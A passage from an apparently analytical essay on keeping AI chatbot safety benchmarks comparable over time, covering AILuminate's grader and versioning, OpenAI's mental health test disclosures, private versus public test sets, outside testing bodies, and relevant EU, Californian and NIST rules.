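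The reference is also meant to offset errors by AILuminate's automated grader, which rarely misses a violation but raises many false alarms. Ghosh and colleagues argue that comparing a chatbot with a reference subject to the same bias substantially reduces the effect on grades. The comparison does help, but false alarms still move the ratio towards 1. Suppose a chatbot's true violation rate is 0.8% and the reference's is 2%, a ratio of 0.4. If the grader catches every violation but also flags 1% of harmless responses, the measured ratio is 0.6, and the chatbot is graded Good instead of Very Good.

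MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow companies to compare official results only if they come from the same benchmark version and language, and require anyone quoting a grade to state the version, the language and the date they retrieved it. For MLPerf, its older family of computing speed tests, MLCommons also keeps a table of which versions are compatible. Such a table is more helpful than a ban on all comparisons between versions.

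The rule works only if readers can tell which version a grade belongs to, and they cannot always do so. Version 1.1 is the latest release that MLCommons has described, in *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, and insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) dates it to February 2025. But MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, which lists grades, is labeled 1.0, as was the description of the safety benchmark on MLCommons' main AILuminate page in early 2026. Publishing S and the reference's score beside each grade would let readers see which of them had changed.

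### A model record for OpenAI's mental health tests

The table shows how much of such a record OpenAI, a leading developer, already publishes for its simulated conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. It is based on the August 2026 system card.

| Item | Disclosed | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol, August version, at its lowest reasoning setting | An exact version identifier |
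| Baseline | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | Nothing important |
| Conversations | Adversarial simulations built around cases that existing models handled badly | Which models' failures; the number of conversations |
| Simulated user | Reacts to the model's answers | Which model plays the user, and its instructions |
| Definition and grader | A response fails if it violates OpenAI's safety policies | The version of the policies; the grader and its error rates |
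| Result | Share of responses that comply; whether some changes are significant | Counts and confidence intervals; share of conversations with a failure |
| Safeguards | Switched off in the Production Benchmarks | Whether the same applies to the simulations |
| Comparability | A warning against comparing scores with earlier cards | A version number; a list of what changed |
| Live use | No increase in bad responses in online experiments | Rates, counts and length of the experiments |

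The record supports a comparison between Sol and the model it replaced, but not a longer series. OpenAI reported 91% compliance on self-harm in October 2025, measured on a challenge set of recorded conversations, and 90.1% in August 2026, measured on simulations. Because the tests differ, the closeness of the two figures is a coincidence and doesn't show that compliance stayed the same. If OpenAI still has the October 2025 model, running it on the simulations would provide a comparable earlier figure. For future editions, a version number and the counts would be the easiest additions.

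### Frozen, public or private?

Critics of frozen tests object that the prompts leak and that developers train on them, deliberately or not. The usual remedy is to keep some prompts hidden. MLCommons balanced AILuminate's public and hidden sets to give similar scores, so a chatbot that fails 0.2% of the public prompts and 1% of the hidden ones has probably learned the public ones. Hidden prompts can also leak, because testing a model through its developer's servers requires MLCommons to send the prompts there, and MLCommons warns that recording them can easily lead to their inclusion in training data. Developers can also run an online practice test with the official private grader, so they could tune a model to that grader's quirks without seeing an official prompt.

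MLCommons seems optimistic in believing that developers have little or no long-term incentive to cheat. MLCommons (2026) announced a programme that will turn benchmark results into a risk label for purchasing decisions, and the more sales depend on a label, the more a developer gains from improving its score by any means. MLCommons also promises private benchmarks that models have not saturated, which reduce the risk of cheating but make it necessary to link older results to newer ones.

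Outsiders, however, cannot check private tests. MLCommons does not show developers which official prompts their model failed, and it keeps secret both the grader and the rule for combining the grader's parts. OpenAI could read the prompts behind GPT-5.5's failure rate on hate, so it was able to discover that permitted translations had inflated the rate. A developer that suspected a similar fault in a private test could only ask the tester to look. Testers can partly remedy this by releasing old prompts when they retire them and letting an independent auditor read the current ones under a confidentiality agreement. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of the test, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character. The hash proves that the test has stayed the same, but it is not evidence of the test's quality.

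Using a fixed, private core set together with a public practice set and a regular supply of new prompts seems better than using any one of them alone. The private set is the most worth protecting, so testers should use it sparingly, perhaps once per major release.

Ghosh and colleagues consider it almost impossible to use prompts recorded from unknowing users, because of privacy and the nature of the material. But a developer can keep a comparable series on real conversations without publishing transcripts. It can publish the number of conversations of each kind and the number with a harmful response, as Waymo does with miles and crashes, and merge any groups so small that someone could be identified. Auditors could check the calculation on the developer's own computers, though outsiders would still have to trust that the sample was fair.

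The cost of rerunning an old model depends on the test. Answering 12,000 single prompts with 500 tokens (word fragments) each produces 6 million tokens, which would cost about $60 at an assumed $10 per million. Long agent tasks cost far more, and someone has to keep outdated software working. But a developer could load the model just once for each new edition of the test, and regrade stored responses when only the grader has changed.

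### Should outsiders hold the tests?

An outside organisation can test every company's models in the same way, and has less reason than the company does to change the method when a result is disappointing. Car safety has a precedent in Euro NCAP, which has published crash ratings since 1997. It revises its tests regularly and warns that ratings from different periods are not directly comparable.

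AILuminate, which is voluntary, falls short of this. MLCommons' page of grades lists models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA that qualified for testing but do not appear in the results, because their developers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave them out. If developers withdraw mainly bad results, the published average will look better than the true one. Google and Microsoft back MLCommons' assurance programme, and employees of AI companies helped develop the benchmark. MLCommons says its open process and its directors' legal duties protect against conflicts of interest.

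These are reasons to improve outside testing rather than leave all testing to developers. An outside body would be more credible if it had many funders and developers agreed before each test to let it publish any result. It still could not replace estimates from production traffic, which only the developer can make. The most practical division of work is for outsiders to hold the frozen tests and audit the developer's figures on real use.

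### What rules and official guidance require

No major rule yet requires an AI developer to publish a safety series that stays comparable over time. Several require pieces of the record.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories keep old versions of a model's documentation for ten years after its release, which would help anyone reconstructing a trend. For the most powerful models, they also carry out rigorous evaluations and report the results to the EU's AI Office. The code comes closest to comparability when it lets a developer skip independent outside evaluation if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been assessed, judged partly by benchmark scores. But this compares two models only once, and the code does not require anyone to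 rerun old models, keep a frozen test or publish a trend.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain material changes to their safety frameworks. A framework is the developer's general plan for managing risk, so a change to a single test or grader need not appear in it. The law does not require scores to be comparable from one report to the next. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes most of the harms in OpenAI's mental health tests, because it covers only incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

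Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms now report on content moderation using common templates with the same categories and reporting periods, which makes it much easier to follow one platform from year to year. However, the templates count actions such as notices and removals, not how much of what users see is harmful. A rise in removals, like a rise in reports of child abuse material, could mean more harm or better detection. The templates also do not require chatbot developers to measure how often their models give harmful answers.

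In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued voluntary draft guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models. It recommends that testers quantify uncertainty and share the details of how they ran a test, both of which make later comparison easier.

International agreement is at a similarly early stage. According to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026), a network that includes the British, American and EU institutes agreed in February on principles of reproducibility and transparency, but left open what information evaluators should share. MLCommons is contributing to ISO/IEC 42119-8, a planned international standard on what makes a good benchmark. A clause on version numbers and overlapping editions would fit there, though following it would be voluntary unless a law or a customer required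 it.
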